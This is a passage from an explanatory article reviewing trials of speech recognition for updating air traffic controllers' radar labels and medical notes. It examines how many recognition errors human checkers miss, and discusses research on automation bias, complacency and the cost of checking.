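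The trial may have made checking slightly easier than it would be at work. A screen beside the radar display showed a running log of the words and commands the software recognised. The developers considered the log a showcase rather than part of the experiment, but controllers could have used it to spot errors. Controllers also seem to have adapted to the software. It recognised 92.4% of full commands when they were using it and 91.8% when it only processed their speech in the background, a difference Ahrenhold and colleagues attribute to clearer speech.

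### Time saved and time spent checking

Controllers spent 12,700 seconds entering values in the manual runs, a quarter of the total simulation time. With the software, they spent 405 seconds, 31 times less. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2023) give a slightly higher manual figure of 12,800 seconds in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety*.

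These figures leave out time spent checking, because Helmke and colleagues define clicking time as the time from opening a menu to clicking on the chosen value. Each entry took about 2.4 seconds in the manual runs and 3.2 seconds with the software, so the whole saving comes from making fewer entries.

In a later article, *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates*, Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2024) give a more useful figure. They estimate that the software still saves more than a third of the time for label updates once checking is included. If the baseline is the same 12,700 seconds, controllers needed about 2.0 seconds per command by hand and at most 1.3 seconds for checking and correcting with the software. That saving is worthwhile but much smaller than a factor of 31.

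The trial also measured how much attention controllers had to spare. Ten minutes into each run, a side task became available for ten minutes on a separate touchscreen. It showed the name of a colour printed in a different colour, and the controller had to select the colour of the print. Controllers could do as many of these items as the traffic allowed.

| Traffic | Correct answers, manual | Correct answers, with software |
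|---|---|---|
| Medium | 34.3 | 47.8 |
| Heavy | 19.9 | 34.2 |

With the software, controllers gave as many correct answers in the side task in heavy traffic as they did in medium traffic without it. Across both traffic levels, the difference between working with and without the software is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.3%). Ahrenhold and colleagues interpret this as spare capacity for unexpected events. That is plausible, but controllers who checked the labels less often would also have had more time for the side task. The developers do not report separately how many label errors arose during those ten minutes.

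### What the controllers thought of it

Controllers rated their workload modestly lower with the software on most questionnaires. Their ratings during the simulation, given every five minutes on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 2.87 without the software and 2.63 with it (p = 3.1%). The benefit was mainly in heavy traffic, where the average fell from 3.26 to 2.87. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire with a ten-point scale, the average over six questions fell by 0.41 points (p = 4.4%). Ratings for physical demand and effort fell by about twice as much, which fits a tool that mainly saves clicking.

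In another questionnaire, controllers rated the effort of 15 specific activities on a seven-point scale. One activity, recognising a mismatch between the available data and the traffic picture, is close to checking a label. Controllers rated it 0.42 points more effortful with the software (p = 6.9%). With so many questions, one result like this could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if the software turns a typing task into a checking task.

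Controllers did not feel more successful with the software, even though their labels contained fewer errors. Ahrenhold and colleagues write that controllers tended to believe they had performed better without it, at least in heavy traffic. Their table shows this tendency in medium traffic instead, where controllers rated their success 0.38 points lower with the software (p = 7.6%). In heavy traffic, there was almost no difference. The question may also have confused some controllers, because a low score meant a poor result on this question but a good one on all the others. The evidence that controllers thought they did better without the software is therefore weak.

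Controllers trusted the system more with the software than without it, by 0.82 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.5%). Most of the increase came from higher ratings of the system's usefulness (up 1.66 points) and of their confidence when working with it (up 1.17 points). Ratings of its reliability and accuracy rose by only about 0.2 points, which could be chance. The controllers seem to have liked the software without concluding that it was more accurate than manual entry. That was sensible, because the software gets wrong or misses one command in 13.

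Controllers' trust in the software rose by 1.12 points in heavy traffic but by only 0.48 points in medium traffic, where the increase could be due to chance. Yet the software was slightly less accurate in heavy traffic, recognising 91.7% of full commands compared with 92.7%. Ahrenhold and colleagues suggest that controllers in heavy traffic had "less time to create doubts" and had to use the system as it was. If that is right, trust rose more when controllers had less time to check whether the entries were correct.

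Controllers also reported slightly better awareness of the traffic situation, including a lower risk of forgetting to enter values. They rated the software's potential to cause human errors at 3 out of 10, where 10 is the worst.

All of these opinions rest on a single day's use. Each controller used the software for 70 minutes in the measured runs and for part of the training run. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess long-term use. After months of use, controllers could get better at spotting the software's typical errors, or they could check less often because most entries are right.

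## Other trials in which people checked speech recognition

Most other trials of speech recognition for controllers measured how well the software recognised commands, how much work it saved and what controllers thought of it, but did not count the errors that remained after checking. The Vienna trial counted both wrong and missing entries, the Düsseldorf trial counted only missing ones, and the later tower and Frankfurt trials counted neither. More evidence comes from simulation pilots, who check commands that somebody else has spoken, and from doctors, who proofread dictated notes.

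### Düsseldorf approach, 2015

Eight controllers, four from Germany and four from Austria, guided simulated arrivals to one runway at Düsseldorf. In one scenario, they handled the whole approach for an hour, with about 35 arrivals, a short runway closure and an emergency. In the other, they handled only the final part of the approach for 45 minutes, with aircraft arriving at a rate of 60 an hour. This exceeded the legal limit for one runway, so the controllers had to put aircraft in holding patterns or lengthen their paths.

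Each controller worked both scenarios with the mouse alone and with speech recognition. Recognised values appeared in yellow, and the controller could confirm, correct or reject them. The software accepted untouched values after 20 seconds. The developers reported a command recognition rate above 95% and an error rate below 1.7%, but these figures come from the preceding project, not these runs.

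Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues (2017) transcribed all the clearances and worked out how many had never been entered in the label (*Increasing ATM Efficiency with Assistant Based Speech Recognition*).

| Scenario | Missing entries, mouse only | Missing entries, with speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Whole approach | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Final approach only | 6.7% | 4.4% |

Two controllers account for much of the difference. With the mouse alone, they left out about a quarter of their entries in the whole approach and about 14% in the final approach. Without them, the average for the whole approach is 8.0% with the mouse alone and 5.1% with the software, and for the final approach it is 4.1% and 3.7%. In the final approach, three of the eight controllers missed more entries with the software than without it. The software seems to have helped most with people who skip many entries when making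 them by hand.

The developers did not report how many wrong values remained in the labels. This omission probably makes the software look better than a full count would, because in Vienna the software reduced missing entries much more than added ones. They treated missing entries as a measure of efficiency, along with the number of landings and the length of flights, so they were not trying to measure how well controllers caught the software's errors.

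With speech recognition, controllers rated their workload lower and sorted playing cards, a side task, about twice as fast. As in Vienna, less careful checking could explain part of the difference.

### Prague and Vienna controllers on a Thales display, 2019

In *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech Recognition Assisted Radar Label Maintenance*, Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues tested a commercial recogniser from Nuance with a Thales radar display. Four controllers from Prague and two from Vienna each worked four runs, two with speech recognition and two without. The recogniser used a language pack for British speakers, and the developers did not adapt it to Czech or Austrian accents.

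The speech recogniser recognised between 31% and 82% of commands, depending on the controller. Before filtering, it got between 14.7% and 22.6% wrong. A plausibility check reduced the error rate to between 4.8% and 6.6%, but also rejected some correct commands. The developers had aimed for a recognition rate above 85% and an error rate below 2.5%.

Controllers did not have to confirm correct values, but the developers told them to correct every wrong one. Handovers to another controller have no value to display, so the callsign changed colour instead, and the controller had some time to reject the handover before the software transferred the flight.

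Nobody counted the errors that controllers left in the labels. An expert sat beside them and tallied correctly displayed commands with pen strokes, but this measured the recogniser's accuracy rather than how well the controllers checked its output. Kleinert and colleagues named undetected wrong values as a risk. They also judged the number of severe human errors tolerable for the Prague controllers but not for the Vienna controllers, without giving a number for either group.

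In the trial, correcting the poor recogniser's errors took too much of the controllers' capacity, even in medium traffic. The software also started processing a call only after the controller had released the transmit button, so controllers often assumed that it had failed and began to enter the command by hand. The recognised value then appeared while they were entering it.

Kleinert and colleagues ranked the failures by how much they disturb the controller. A missed command is the mildest, because the controller only has to do what they would have done without the software. A wrong value is worse, and a command assigned to the wrong aircraft is worst. They concluded that showing nothing is better than showing something wrong. The ranking is based on the work of correcting an error that the controller has noticed, so it doesn't show which errors controllers are most likely to overlook.

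Workload stayed acceptable, but the trial did not show a benefit large enough for controllers to handle more traffic. The developers also concluded that the system was not acceptable, although controllers' level of trust in it was.

### Three tower exercises, 2021 and 2022

Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues, in *Understanding Tower Controller Communication for Support in Air Traffic Control Displays*, compare three exercises with 22 tower controllers in total. Each used different software:

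- In Braunschweig, five Lithuanian and five Austrian controllers each handled three airports from one position. The software recognised 91.4% of commands and got 4.5% wrong when the developers ran it on the recordings afterwards.
- In Asker, Norway, six Hungarian controllers each handled one remote airport at a time. The software recognised 76.0% of commands.
- In Rome, six Italian controllers worked in pairs, one on tower and one on ground control, in a simulation of Sofia airport. The software recognised 64.6% of commands and got 5.1% wrong.

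These rates are not directly comparable. The Rome software handled only six types of command and one command per call. The Norwegian count ignored errors in units, qualifiers and conditions, all of which the Braunschweig count included. The Braunschweig controllers also saw recognition rates below 91.4%. In the runs in which they used the software, it recognised only 82.9% of all commands, and 89.4% of those it could display on the flight strips.

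All three systems accepted the recognised commands unless the controller intervened. The Braunschweig system accepted them after ten seconds. In Asker, a small window let the controller accept or reject each command, and the developers logged each choice. The log could have shown how often controllers accepted wrong commands, but Ohneiser and colleagues do not report the results. The log might have been hard to interpret anyway, because the controllers often tested the software by pronouncing a callsign differently or saying the wrong one on purpose.

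None of the exercises has a published count of remaining errors, and the workload results are also weak. After each run, controllers in Braunschweig and Rome gave similar workload ratings with and without the software. The Braunschweig controllers also rated their workload every five minutes, and those ratings were slightly lower with the software. Traffic was light to medium, so there was not much workload to reduce. The Norwegian exercise had no comparable runs without the software. The Rome exercise always used the same order of runs, so practice could explain any difference there.

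Some controllers in Braunschweig said that checking the strips slowed them down, because without the software they made the entries while speaking. Controllers in Asker wanted faster output because they did not want to keep checking the system while they worked.

The Asker controllers also said that manual entry had given them an opportunity for "self-checking", which they lost when the software took over. Someone who enters a clearance by hand has to think about it a second time and may notice a mistake. The output of speech recognition can also reveal a slip of the tongue, but these exercises did not measure whether this makes up for the lost self-checking. In Braunschweig, participants also tended to rely too much on the software when it worked well.

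### Taxiing aircraft at Frankfurt, 2022

The Frankfurt trial is the largest of the controller trials discussed here. Fourteen apron controllers, who direct aircraft between the parking positions and the runways, took part over five days in the airport's training simulator. Three controllers worked at a time, each with a simulation pilot, and the traffic was heavier than usual. Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues report in *Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition* that the software recognised 88.7% of commands and got 4.3% wrong. With perfect detection of where each call starts and ends, the figures would have been 91.8% and 3.2%.

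If a command was plausible, the system carried it out on the display immediately, for example by drawing a taxi route, without the controller having to accept it. The controller had to act only if something was wrong or missing. There was an undo button for handovers, but controllers usually corrected a wrong route by entering the right one over it.

Manual inputs fell by 85% with speech recognition, but the developers did not count uncorrected errors. This makes the 85% hard to interpret, because a controller who ignores an error makes fewer inputs than one who fixes it. Kleinert and colleagues saw controllers skip some corrections, and explain that a missing entry often has no direct consequence for the controller. For example, if the software misses a pushback command, the simulation pilot still pushes the aircraft back, and only the controller's display is wrong.

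The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors the controllers corrected. If the controllers had corrected every error, they would have made at least one manual input for each command the software missed or got wrong.

| Command | Commands missed or wrong | Manual inputs, as a share of those made without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Push back | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Stop before a taxiway | 10.7% | 4.9% |
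| Give way to another aircraft | 30.4% | 18.4% |

For these three commands, controllers made about half as many inputs as full correction would have required. The true share may be lower, because the failure rates assume perfect detection of each call and controllers also skipped some entries when they worked by hand, but some failures may not have needed a correction. Taxi routes do not fit the pattern, because controllers still made 21% of their usual routing inputs although the software failed on only about 13% of the commands that specify a route. Changing a route may take several inputs, or controllers may have changed routes for other reasons. The estimate is crude, but it is close to the half that controllers seem to have corrected in Vienna.

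The controllers' comments about checking changed during the project. In *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (2023), the developers quote a remark from early simulations, when the software made many more errors. Controllers had to check that everything was correct whenever someone spoke to them, so "you are less free in your timing". They also expected the callsign to light up and wondered what had gone wrong when it did not. They waited for the software to respond or felt they always had to check it, which interrupted their work.

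Controllers stopped making such complaints once the software recognised most commands, and the developers take this as support for their safety assessment. Checking may have become easy, and controllers did say that they could always see whether there was an error. But they may also have stopped complaining because they were checking less, and without a count of the remaining errors there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

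Another remark suggests that controllers left some of the errors on purpose: "If something takes too long, you leave it out." According to the same feedback, this was fine as long as the pilot did the right thing, and a wrong entry could at worst cause a false alarm. That was reasonable in a simulator without automatic alarms, but it may not be in a control room where other tools rely on the entries.

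The workload results were mostly good. Average workload fell from 9.7 to 7.5 on a 20-point scale. Controllers also did the colour-naming side task that the Vienna controllers did later that year. At two of the three positions they gave more correct answers with the software (51 instead of 33, and 114 instead of 90), but at the third the number fell from 57 to 53. Controllers were also more willing to give an aircraft its own route when they only had to say it, whereas without the software they tended to keep the standard route.

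### Simulation pilots, 2023 and 2024

Simulation pilots have a stronger reason to correct errors. They enter each spoken instruction into the simulator, which then moves the aircraft. If they accept a wrong altitude, the aircraft flies to it and the controller can see the error on the radar display. At Frankfurt, speech recognition cut the simulation pilots' manual inputs by only 60%. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction partly to the errors the pilots had to correct and partly to their other tasks.

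Helmke and colleagues later counted the errors that simulation pilots left uncorrected. They recorded 107 runs with 18 controllers, who handled high-altitude traffic over northern Germany. Two simulation pilots with a few hours of training did a job that might otherwise have needed four people. The software showed the recognised commands on the strip for each flight, and the simulation pilot could accept, reject or edit them. One click accepted all the commands for that aircraft, so a simulation pilot could accept a wrong command along with a correct one.

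The developers had trained the speech-to-text engine on Vienna approach traffic, and its vocabulary lacked many of the local waypoint names. In the last round of runs, in April 2024, it gave the simulation pilots 85.1% of the commands correctly. It made 283 errors, including missed commands. The pilots corrected at least 206 of them (73%). The other 77, or 4.5% of all the commands the pilots should have entered, counted as uncorrected. The pilots may have fixed some of these later, because a correction counted only if it came within 30 seconds of a wrong output, or within 60 seconds if there was no output.

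The most serious of the remaining errors were 23 missing altitudes. In most cases the software had shown no altitude and the simulation pilot did not enter one. This fits the definition of an omission error, although in some cases the aircraft had already reached the altitude, so no entry was necessary. Simulation pilots also entered five wrong altitudes, such as flight level 290 instead of 390. The larger number of missing altitudes does not prove that they are harder to notice than wrong ones, because the software missed far more commands than it got wrong.

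Waypoints caused the most trouble overall. A simulation pilot who doesn't know the area may not understand a name like "mobsa" when the controller says it, and so can't tell whether the software got it right. Many ignored instructions that included waypoints. The developers raised the recognition rate for instructions to fly directly to a waypoint from 18.0% in 2023 to 40.9% in April 2024, but the share that the software got wrong also rose, from 8.2% to 19.3%. For people who could not recognise a wrong name, the additional errors outweighed the benefit of seeing the correct name more often.

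Helmke and colleagues argue that the remaining errors probably did not come from trusting the software too much. Their evidence is a set of runs in March 2024, when a wrong setting made the recordings noisy. The simulation pilots knew that the output was unreliable, yet they left about 9% of commands wrong or missing, more than in April. But the software also made many more errors in March, so the pilots could have checked more carefully and still left more errors. The comparison therefore does not rule out overtrust. The developers had not yet done any runs without speech recognition, which would show how many errors simulation pilots make by themselves.

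Controllers might do better or worse than the simulation pilots. A controller knows what they said, while a simulation pilot must hear and understand another person's instruction. However, the controller's aircraft follows the spoken clearance even if the label is wrong, so nothing on the radar display immediately draws attention to the error.

### Medical dictation and AI-drafted notes

Doctors have long dictated notes to speech recognition software and signed the result. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 notes by 144 physicians from dictation to signature and compared each version with the original recording and the patient's medical record.

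| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with at least one error | Share of errors that involved clinical information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 7.4 | 96.3% | 15.8% |
| After a transcriptionist's review | 0.4 | 58.1% | 26.9% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 42.4% | 25.9% |

Transcriptionists removed about 95% of the errors, far more than the controllers in Vienna did. They are professional editors whose main task is checking the text against the recording. The physicians' own review removed only a small part of the original errors, but few were left by then. The errors that survived were more likely to involve clinical information, so the reviewers seem to have been somewhat better at removing harmless errors than important ones.

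Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2017) studied a task closer to label filling in *Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition for Documentation in the Electronic Health Record*. Thirty-five emergency department clinicians completed set tasks in a commercial record system, using either speech recognition or a keyboard and mouse. They took 18% longer with speech recognition, and the researchers observed 138 errors, compared with 32 with keyboard and mouse. The poor connection between the recogniser and the record system may have contributed. In the Vienna trial, by contrast, labels had fewer errors with the software, so speech recognition does not reliably make records more accurate. Its effect on accuracy depends on the recogniser, the interface and how well people do the same job by hand.

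The very low error rates that transcriptionists achieve are not a good guide to what controllers can do, because proofreading a note differs from checking an altitude. A note is long, and the writer can easily read what they meant to say instead of what is there, but a wrong word often breaks the grammar or the meaning of its sentence. An altitude cell offers no such clue, since 5,000 looks just as normal there as 4,000. The controller has only one value to check and has just spoken it, which should make the comparison easy, but has to make it within seconds while listening to the pilot. A doctor can usually read the note again later.

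Newer medical software drafts a whole note from a recorded conversation between doctor and patient. Checking such a note is even less like label filling. Doctors didn't dictate the sentences, so they have to check them against their memory of the conversation rather than their own wording. They also need to notice statements that nobody made and important things that the draft leaves out. This is more like a simulation pilot checking another person's instruction than a controller checking their own.

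### How the trials compare

The percentages in the last column do not all measure the same thing. The Düsseldorf figures leave out wrong values, and the simulation pilots had a time limit for corrections. The trials also differ in too many other ways to show whether requiring a click leads to fewer errors than automatic acceptance.

| Trial | People checking | Recogniser accuracy | How an entry was accepted | Errors left after checking |
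|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna approach, 2022 | 12 controllers | 92.1% right, 2.8% wrong | Click, or no action for 10 seconds | 3.4% of commands |
| Düsseldorf approach, 2015 | 8 controllers | Over 95% right, under 1.7% wrong (preceding project) | Click, or no action for 20 seconds | 4.9% and 4.4% missing; wrong values not reported |
| Thales display, 2019 | 6 controllers | 31–82% right, 4.8–6.6% wrong | No confirmation needed | Not counted |
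| Three-airport tower, Braunschweig, 2022 | 10 controllers | 91.4% right, 4.5% wrong (from recordings) | No action for 10 seconds | Not counted |
| Remote tower, Asker, 2021 | 6 controllers | 76.0% right | Automatic unless rejected | Not counted |
| Tower and ground, Rome, 2022 | 6 controllers | 64.6% right, 5.1% wrong | Automatic unless changed | Not counted |
| Frankfurt apron, 2022 | 14 controllers | 88.7% right, 4.3% wrong | Immediate, with later correction | Not counted |
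| Simulation pilots, April 2024 | 2 simulation pilots per run | 85.1% right | Click | 4.5% of commands |
| Dictated medical notes, 2016 | Transcriptionists, then physicians | 7.4 errors per 100 words | Physician's signature | 0.3 errors per 100 words |

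## Automation bias and complacency: why checkers miss errors

A controller can spot the false 5,000 feet on the Air Serbia label just by comparing it with what they said a few seconds earlier. Yet the controllers in Vienna seem to have left about half of the software's errors uncorrected. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the early 1990s, first in people monitoring aircraft systems and more recently in people reviewing AI output. A common explanation is that people look where they expect to find something new or wrong. Every correct entry makes an error seem less likely, so they check a reliable aid less often.

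A controller who does look at the label can still miss the error. They may look at the altitude while planning the next aircraft's turn, and read the number they expect. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists among controllers' weaknesses the detection of unexpected, infrequent events and a tendency to perceive what one expects. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found that airline pilots, when describing how they had made their decisions in a simulator, tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. The pilots may have misremembered the cues rather than misperceived them, but either error could spoil a comparison between a label and a spoken clearance.

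Eye tracking can show that a controller looked at the right cell, but it can't prove that the controller took in the number. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) used eye tracking to study why controllers in digital towers miss warnings.

### Which effects apply to a busy controller

Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability warrants, while automation bias means relying on its output instead of checking for oneself. A controller who handles three more aircraft without glancing at the Air Serbia label may be complacent. One who looks at the label, sees 5,000 and assumes that is what they said shows automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the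 automated task for a person's attention. This happens in approach control, where the controller has to talk, listen and plan while the software fills in the labels.

Vigilance decline is a drop in detection during a long, monotonous watch for rare events. It is a less likely explanation for the Vienna results because controllers there gave more than seven commands a minute that belonged in a label, which kept them busy. It could matter more on a quiet night shift, which the approach trials did not simulate.

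People also miss more targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew the share of cancerous cells in each block of images. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. A majority vote among seven students made the result worse, because voting doesn't help when most voters make the same mistake.

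The prevalence effect could apply to controllers even though they encounter errors often. At the Vienna rates, the software displayed a wrong value about every five and a half minutes and missed a command about every two and a half minutes, but only 2.4% of the commands for the label were wrong, a much smaller share than the 10% in the blood cell experiment.

It is probably weaker for label checking, though. Blood cells are hard for students to classify, so an unsure student can reasonably lean towards the more common answer, whereas a controller who remembers saying 4,000 can tell that 5,000 on the screen is wrong. Low prevalence is more likely to cause missed errors by making controllers look less often, or by making them more likely to accept a label when they no longer remember exactly what they said.

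### Experiments with imperfect automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught was constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

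After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or changing, so the competing tasks must have been part of the problem. A speech recogniser resembles the constant condition more than the changing one. Its accuracy differs between controllers, but its overall accuracy was almost the same in medium and heavy traffic, so controllers may not get periods of poor performance that remind them to check.

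In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested omission and commission errors more directly. Eighty students did a simulated flight task for a little over an hour. They kept a marker on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, contains detailed results.

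The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Events | Number | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The two groups are most fairly compared on the events that the aid did not announce, because neither group got a prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.18. The comparison is less informative for wrong instructions, because the group without the aid had nothing to mislead it. Still, students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

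Students with the aid did better overall than those without it. The published abstract says that people without the aid did better, which is true only for the events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gave almost exactly the 88 correct responses they would have given by obeying it every time. They caught between five and six of its 12 failures but made about five mistakes on events it had handled correctly.

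The 12 failures came about as often as wrong values did in Vienna, roughly one every five and a half minutes, so seeing an error every few minutes doesn't reliably keep people alert. The students followed most of the wrong instructions even though they knew the aid made mistakes. They even underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was about 94% by Skitka's measures.

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) found a similar problem in experienced, fully qualified controllers, who might not behave like students with no experience. In a simulation of "Free Flight", a concept in which pilots share decisions that controllers now make alone, an automated aid warned the controllers of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and had a lower workload than without it. In a second experiment with an imperfect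 aid, they were better at detecting a particular conflict when they worked manually.

This is the closest of the classic experiments to air traffic control, but a single conflict is a narrow basis for an estimate. Detecting that conflict is also harder than checking a label, because the controller has to work out where two aircraft will be several minutes later. The experiment does show that training and experience in air traffic control are not enough to prevent the problem.

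### Recent experiments with AI output

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to compare greenhouse gas figures with tables from company reports, a task that resembles checking a label. The workers thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and built in errors. Each worker checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

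The workers caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits, about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong year or category in the table, and only 31% of the errors they could notice only by applying the task's definitions. Of these errors, wrong digits are the most similar to an altitude recorded as 5,000 instead of 4,000. The workers missed almost one in five of them, even though they had the correct number in front of them, they spent an average of 48 seconds on each figure, and most of the scored figures were wrong.

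Workers who had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong marked fewer figures than those who only had to mark them. The first group missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy did not suffer. Controllers probably wouldn't see the same drop in wrong rejections, because someone who has just said "four thousand" is already unlikely to reject a correct 4,000. The extra effort of entering a correction would mostly lead them to correct fewer errors.

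Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, but this had no clear effect on how people checked the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in contrast, says that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Three figures may be too few to have this effect. Workers with a more favourable attitude towards AI missed more errors, but Beck and colleagues measured this attitude rather than changing it, so it may not be the cause.

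Distrusting a particular answer doesn't always stop people from accepting it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment, mostly with nurses, in which participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The same article contrasts this with an experiment on 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 57 studies and reports both excessive reliance and excessive distrust. Evidence that people rely too much on automation in one job therefore doesn't show that they do so in another.

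Most of this research also provides little evidence about what happens after months of use. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten gave any participants feedback on whether their answers were right, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed during the experiment. None randomly varied whether people got this feedback.

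Controllers often don't find out that they have missed an error. If they overlook a wrong altitude and nothing happens, it looks like another correct entry. A controller who notices half of the wrong values in Vienna would see an error rate of 1.2% instead of 2.4%. They might then check less often, miss more errors and think even better of the software. Nobody has tested this in a label-filling trial. Overestimating the software's reliability also can't be the whole explanation, because the students in Skitka's experiment followed wrong instructions even though they thought the aid was less reliable than it was.

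### What changes when the checker has just said the answer

Most participants in these experiments had to find or work out the correct answer, whereas the controller has just spoken it. This should make errors much easier to catch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and an altitude that the controller has just assigned is among the easiest outputs to verify.

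*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Participants first made their own identification, then saw advice that could contradict it and decided whether to switch. The public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, far below the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that people who commit to an answer first are less likely to give it up. The controller should be more certain than these participants, who could doubt their own identification.

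However, knowing the answer helps the controller only while they compare it with the label. The experimenters asked the cadets to stop and decide, but nobody asks the controller to. The pilot's readback could help, because the controller hears "four thousand" again while the label shows 5,000. But listening for a pilot's mistake and reading a number on the screen are separate tasks, and a correct readback may make the controller feel that there is nothing left to check.

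Postponing the check makes it harder. In Vienna, a command that belonged in a label came every eight seconds on average, though some came together in one call. A controller who waits until after the next call to check the Air Serbia altitude may have several similar numbers in mind and be less sure which belongs to which flight.

Knowing the answer also helps less when no new value appears on the aircraft's label, because nothing prompts the controller to check. The same was true of the events that Skitka's aid failed to announce. Controllers may also miss their own slips of the tongue. A controller who meant 4,000 but said 5,000 may read the 5,000 on the label as the number they intended.

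The simulation pilots were checking somebody else's words, yet they corrected a larger share of the errors than the controllers in Vienna, who were checking their own. Although the pilots had a stronger reason to correct errors, the trials don't suggest that speaking the command makes people excellent checkers.

### Expertise, instructions and accountability

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

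Mammograms need interpretation, so these losses are probably much larger than those to expect when controllers check an altitude. Parasuraman and Manzey similarly found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Experience may help controllers in a different way, because they learn which clearances make sense and would notice an altitude that conflicts with the traffic. It helps less when the wrong altitude would also have been a sensible clearance.

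Telling people to check has disappointing results. In a second experiment, Skitka and her colleagues told some of 144 students that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Some worked alone, while others shared responsibility for monitoring with a partner.

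| Instructions | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, plus an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference, and students who received it still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, and neither the "Verify" prompt nor the partner reduced either kind of error. General warnings can fail too. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when told that the system was unreliable.

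An explanation might help with commission errors because it gives people something specific to do when the aid gives a prompt. In an omission error there is no prompt to remind them of the explanation. If the same is true of controllers, a briefing about wrong values in the label would do little to help them notice missing values, which were the more common failure in Vienna.

In these studies, people who felt accountable made fewer errors, but trying to make them accountable had no clear effect. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. These are correlations, and conscientious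 people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but those workers did no better than the rest. The bonus was only £0.75, though, and controllers have much stronger professional reasons to care about their work.

### When it makes sense not to check

Missing an error isn't proof of bias. A controller who checked every entry carefully would have less time for the traffic, and most checks would find nothing. Let e be the share of entries that are wrong, d the chance that a check reveals an error, H the harm that correcting it prevents, and C the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

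e × d × H > C

Suppose that 2.4% of entries are wrong, a check reveals 90% of the errors, and each check takes one second of attention. Checking is then justified only if correcting an error is worth more than about 46 seconds of the controller's attention. If better software halves the error rate to 1.2%, the threshold doubles to about 93 seconds. A sensible controller would therefore check less as the software improves, which would cancel some of the benefit of greater accuracy.

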